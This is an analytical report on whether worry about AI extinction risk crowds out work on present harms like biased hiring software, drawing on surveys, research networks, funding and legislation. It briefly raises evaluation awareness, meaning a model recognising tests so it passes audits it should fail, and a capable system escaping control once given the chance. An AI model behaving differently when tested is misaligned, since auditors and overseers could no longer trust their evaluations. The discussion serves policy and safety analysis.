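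Trippenbach and colleagues want more action against AI risks, including extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI. They write that warnings of mortal danger had moved them, so they had little reason to want this result. They advise campaigning on jobs and children and using the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce larger risks. If campaigners follow this advice, worry about extinction could bring more publicity to some present harms, though not necessarily to biased résumé screening.

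Many people can agree with a warning even if few act on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The question placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without ranking AI risk above anything else.

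### News coverage and internet searches

News coverage doesn't seem to have neglected present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news articles emphasized tangible harms to society more than research papers did. But Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines that found alarmist coverage often had existential themes. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still scarce. It describes an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for health care. None of these studies can show whether stories about extinction replaced stories about discrimination.

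Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a December 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. He compared interest in present harms before and after the two public appeals. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and for several well-known critics of the industry mostly held steady or rose, and the critics gained followers on Twitter faster than before. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were still funding groups that work on present harms.

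Grunewald also estimated how searches about extinction affected other searches, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were close to zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group against biased AI, rose by about 0.3, but interest in copyright fell by about 0.3. He called this weak evidence, because other events could have influenced both kinds of search. He also noted, in the critics' favour, that three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 covered subjects related to existential risk.

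The review covers less than a year after the appeals and is now three years old. It is evidence against the immediate collapse of interest in present harms that some of the stronger statements from 2023 might suggest. Gradual changes in what researchers study or foundations support would take longer to appear.

Later search data suggest extinction never attracted much sustained public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a present harm drew more public interest to regulation than the warnings about extinction had, although search data don't show what legislators were reading.

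### Should the more severe risk come first?

Even if concern about extinction takes resources from work on present harms, that could be the right choice. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be to be safely ignored. For extinction from AI, he suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 500 times Price's limit.

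Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object that such figures are personal judgments about something unprecedented, not observed frequencies. Price replies that people who manage risks often have to rely on rough expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss extinction, but it doesn't say how to divide a budget. For that, one would need to know how far a given sum reduces the risk. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, that saves

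8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

on average. If a trillion future people also count, the figure is a million. But nobody can measure whether the programme lowered the chance by one in a million or had no effect. An employer that changes its screening tool can run the paired-name audit again and see whether the gap has closed.

Müller and Spielkamp object most strongly to the version of the argument that counts future people. It belongs to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. If there are enough future people, no present harm can outweigh a risk to them, so, as Müller and Spielkamp put it, "one framework is designed to override the other". They also think that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights. This is a serious objection to longtermism, but somebody who counts only the people alive today could still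 give extinction high priority.

Both work for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human abilities. AlgorithmWatch wants governments to assess how AI affects people's rights, involve those affected, and prepare safeguards for an uncertain future.

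Müller and Spielkamp also argue that extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current profits. This is true of vague statements of concern, but some policies that follow from them would threaten profits. A six-month pause in training would have cost the leading companies a great deal, and Newsom partly justified his veto of the catastrophic-risk bill by the burden it would have placed on them.

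### Shared remedies and distraction in reverse

Some work reduces both present harms and existential risk. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Evaluation awareness is an example, because a model that recognises tests could pass both a discrimination audit and a safety test when it should fail them. A reliable way to detect this would help both employers and safety researchers. Rules that require independent testing or incident reporting could also reduce both kinds of risk. Other remedies, such as removing the race direction from a résumé screener, don't reduce existential risk.

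Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They admit that researchers would need to test how common such effects are. If the connection is real, someone who cares only about extinction would still have a reason to fight discrimination by automated systems.

Attention to present harms could also crowd out preparation for extreme ones. Newsom's other stated reason for the veto was that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised ones. That argument helped to defeat a law on catastrophic risk, though the cost to industry may have mattered more to him. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only headlines about immediate harms. They plot that group's ratings of existential risks in the third experiment, but the main article does not estimate how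 much the headlines raised or lowered worry about extinction.

If attention is fixed, attention to either concern leaves less for the other, and the distraction argument alone can't show which should get less. Grunewald ended his review by doubting that the question was worth much debate. He thought people who agreed on how likely and severe the various harms are would have little reason to accuse each other of distraction.

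## Where research, funding and legislation have gone

If the distraction argument is right about institutions, work on present harms should have lost ground in research, funding and legislation while work on extreme risks advanced. Setbacks to work on present harms wouldn't prove the argument on their own, because a rule on hiring software can fail for many reasons. A general move against regulation, for example, would hurt both kinds of work.

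### Two research fields with few shared authors

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) contains the largest count of research on AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They first kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". Many of these were irrelevant, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the titles and abstracts and drop papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442.

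They then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. By this method, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed.

The near tie depends partly on the choice of conferences. Two of the twelve specialise in ethics and supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the one that specialises in secure and trustworthy systems supplied 112. The keyword search also missed 20% of the ethics papers and 9% of the safety papers when tested on papers whose type was already known. The "safety" category is much broader than existential risk. It includes work on stopping today's chatbots from producing harmful content, so the count doesn't measure how much research concerns extinction.

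Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of co-author links stay within one group. For safety researchers the share is 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. It may look odd that the total is higher than both parts, but a link between the groups counts against each of them and only once in the total. Suppose there are s links between two safety authors, e between two ethics authors and c between one of each. Then

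s / (s + c) = 0.735, so s ≈ 2.77c

e / (e + c) = 0.682, so e ≈ 2.14c

(s + e) / (s + e + c) ≈ 4.92 / 5.92 ≈ 83.1%

The figures fit exactly if every author belongs to one of two groups. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had matched terms from both lists, so the calculation seems to have either excluded them or assigned them to one group. If it excluded them, about half of random links between the remaining authors would be within a group. The separation would still be real, but it would apply only to the half of authors with multiple papers who keep to one subject.

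Other results in the paper show a narrower gap. Five or fewer co-authorship steps linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. On this measure, ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the share was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from how co-author networks are structured in general.

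Separation doesn't show that one field displaced the other. Cardiologists and dentists seldom publish together, but not because cardiology has displaced dentistry. Evidence of displacement would include departments cutting fairness posts after hiring more safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller don't claim to have found such evidence. They describe the distraction argument as one source of the divide and decline to judge whether it is right.

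They argue that the divide has spread to policy. They also say that the 2025 International AI Safety Report largely neglected bias, which is too strong, because the report has a section on bias between those on reliability and loss of control.

### Grants for each kind of work

Funding is harder to compare. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a leading funder of work on catastrophic risks, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research.

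These sums don't show which side gets more. Humanity AI also covers education, culture and democracy, so only part of its money will go to problems like biased hiring. The $40 million covers only one call for proposals from one funder. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own research. No public data series appears to track both kinds of funding with the same definitions, so nobody can say whether the share going to present harms has fallen.

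The size of Humanity AI is evidence against a collapse, since the foundations announced it more than two years after the public appeals of 2023. Open Philanthropy's other large causes also included global health and farm animals, so if its donors had never heard of AI extinction, they might have bought more malaria nets rather than paid for audits of résumé screeners.

### What developers report about their models

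A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. Two well-known cards from 2025 had far more material on extreme risks than on discrimination. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had a short section on bias, based on one benchmark, and a long one on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had more than a hundred pages, of which a few covered bias and dozens covered misaligned behaviour and dangerous capabilities.

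Both companies used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes, for instance when a story doesn't reveal which of two people did something. BBQ doesn't ask the model to choose between job applicants, so a good score would not rule out the gaps of up to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found after adding an employer to the prompt.

Concern about catastrophe clearly shaped these system cards, because both companies had promised to test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model and had made no comparable promise about hiring. But a system card has no page limit, so a long chapter on weapons needn't shorten the one on bias. Staff time is more limited than space, but the cards don't show how the companies divide it. Developers also have a commercial reason to test less for discrimination, since their terms make customers responsible for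 using the models lawfully.

### Europe's postponed rules for hiring and courts

The laws differ more clearly in their fate.

| Law | Main target | First planned start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring workers' emotions | Present harms | February 2025 | In force |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Extreme risks | August 2025 | In force |
| EU duties for recruitment and justice systems | Present harms | August 2026 | Start moved to December 2027 |
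| California's frontier-safety law | Extreme risks | January 2026 | Took effect on time |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Present harms | – | Veto in 2025, revised version signed in 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Present harms | February 2026 | Replaced by a narrower law that starts in January 2027 |

Both laws on extreme risks took effect on schedule, while three of the four on present harms were delayed or defeated. We would expect this pattern if the distraction argument were right, so the reasons for each setback matter.

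The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, along with tools that help judges research and interpret the law. Suppliers will have to examine their data for bias, keep records and design their systems so that a person can oversee them. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The accompanying code of practice singles out weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

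The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The rules for recruitment and justice were due a year later, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. A company that sells a résumé screener in Europe therefore has almost another year before these duties begin, while the developer of the underlying model may already have to assess whether it could help someone build a weapon.

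One official reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A supplier that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. There are no standards for model developers, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any. Developers have the code of practice instead, but the European Parliament notes that it doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

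Officials had a code ready for a few model developers and nothing similar for the many suppliers of hiring tools. A critic could fairly ask why, but the standards for high-risk systems have to cover much more, because the rules also apply to systems for schools, border control and policing. Political arguments for the delay were about business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, lists the reasons given as "simplification", "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. These accounts support unfinished standards and deregulation as explanations for the delay more than they support crowding out, though they don't show how officials divided their time.

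### California's veto and reversal

On 29 September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Two weeks later he vetoed the first No Robo Bosses Act, which would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers. Taken alone, these decisions look like evidence that concern about catastrophic risk crowds out protection for workers.

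Newsom's decisions in 2024 and 2026 don't fit the idea that existential risk crowds out other harms. In 2024 he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes. On 30 September 2026 he signed a revised No Robo Bosses Act. The politics had changed by then, though concern about extinction remained. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, presents the signing as a rebuff to President Trump, who had hosted AI executives at the White House the day before.

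Cost to business probably also explains why the frontier bill became law in 2025 and the workplace bill did not. The frontier law applies to a handful of developers, and one of them, Anthropic, had endorsed it. The workplace bill would have applied to employers across the state, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

Under the new Act, an employer can't rely solely on AI to fire or discipline someone. If it relies "primarily" on AI, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or peer reviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which summarises reports by CNBC and the Guardian. The worker must get written notice, a description of the data and the name of someone who can explain the decision. Corroborating a decision takes more than looking over the machine's recommendation, and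 Wilson's participants followed biased advice when they had little other information. Nobody seems to have tested whether requiring reviewers to consult other records helps them catch more errors.

These rules could help the warehouse worker if his employer had used AI to choose whom to dismiss. They wouldn't help the applicant for the payroll job, because they concern discipline and dismissal. California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside those rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses.

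### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law would have required companies that use AI in hiring and similar decisions to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect.

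Industry heavily criticized Colorado's AI law, and its start date was moved from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The AI company xAI then sued. In April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race or sex. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

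Four days later, senators introduced a replacement. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) imposes new duties from 1 January 2027. Developers must give their customers documentation of a tool's uses and limits. Employers must tell people when they are dealing with a tool that materially influences a decision, and must give anyone who gets an adverse result a plain description of the tool's role within 30 days. That person can also correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider.

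The new law might be more useful than the old one to the payroll applicant whose record shows a career gap that never happened, because she could find the parser's mistake and have it corrected. An applicant whose data are accurate but whose score is biased loses more, because the new law mainly requires notice where the old one required prevention. She can still sue under existing discrimination law, but the new law adds no right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action.

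Industry is still pressing for changes. In comments on the draft rules, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked that the duties start at least twelve months after the rules are final, or that the state allow a grace period or stagger the dates (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It objected that the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" wouldn't bind the state later, and that nobody had estimated what the rules would cost.

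Lobbying, a lawsuit and federal opposition are enough to explain Colorado's retreat, without concern about existential risk as a cause. The legislature worked on discrimination during parts of three years, so it is very unlikely to have forgotten the issue.

### Britain's institute drops bias

The clearest case of an official body choosing severe risks over discrimination is the UK's AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

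The institute has limited staff and money, so its work on bias did give way to other work. Most of that work, though, concerns crime and security threats, including present harms such as fraud and child abuse. The government justified the change on grounds of national security, which it linked to economic growth. The institute also kept studying how humans could lose control of AI, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Work on both security and existential risk could therefore have gained from the change, and it isn't clear from the announcement how much each concern influenced the decision.

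The change narrowed the institute's own work, but other British officials still examine hiring tools. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, published audits of AI recruitment suppliers three months before the change, with almost 300 recommendations.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, many legal claims about hiring software depend on the idea of disparate impact. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using it in civil-rights cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

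In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. It reasoned that liability for unequal results, regardless of intent, would pressure employers to discriminate by race to avoid them. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the commission withdrew two old guidance documents on 30 June, and that former agency leaders called the department's opinion a risk to employers. In October the commission voted to withdraw guidance from 2012 on screening out applicants with criminal records (Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to drop decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, probably the ones that contain the four-fifths rule.

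National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion doesn't change the Civil Rights Act or stop private and state-law claims. So it doesn't end *Mobley v. Workday*, whose age claim also rests on a different statute. But an applicant who can't afford a lawyer has lost a federal agency that might have brought the case. Bloomberg Government adds that employers may now find it harder to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias. If they stop, there will be less evidence about whether the tools are biased.

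This is the largest setback for people harmed by biased screening, and concern about existential risk is the least plausible explanation for it. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the constitutional objection in 2009, before the current debate about AI, in a case about a written test for firefighters.

The same administration also cut back work on extreme risks. On his first day in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had addressed discrimination and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Two months later, Wired reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners had removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness". Dropping both is consistent with deregulation and party politics, but not with attention to one crowding out the other, which would have left one in place.

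### Problems that both kinds of research face

People who study hiring bias and people who study loss of control face some of the same technical obstacles, such as evaluation awareness. In both fields, training may also fix a fault only in the situations it covers.

The dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues fit this pattern, since GPT-3.5 improved on GPT-3 only when a question named African Americans. The fairness instructions that Karvonen and Marks tested also stopped working once the prompt described an employer. Instructions aren't training, but in both cases a developer that sees good behaviour in a test has to find out whether it will last when the details change. The change might be a new employer's careers page for a hiring tool, or the first real opportunity to escape control for a far more capable system, which nobody could safely use as a trial.

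Roytburg and Miller recommend testing resistance to manipulation and equal treatment of groups together. They also suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for bias. Karvonen and Marks took a similar approach when they removed the directions for race and gender from a model's activations. Such methods are convenient to try in hiring because researchers can resubmit the same applications afterwards and count how many decisions changed.
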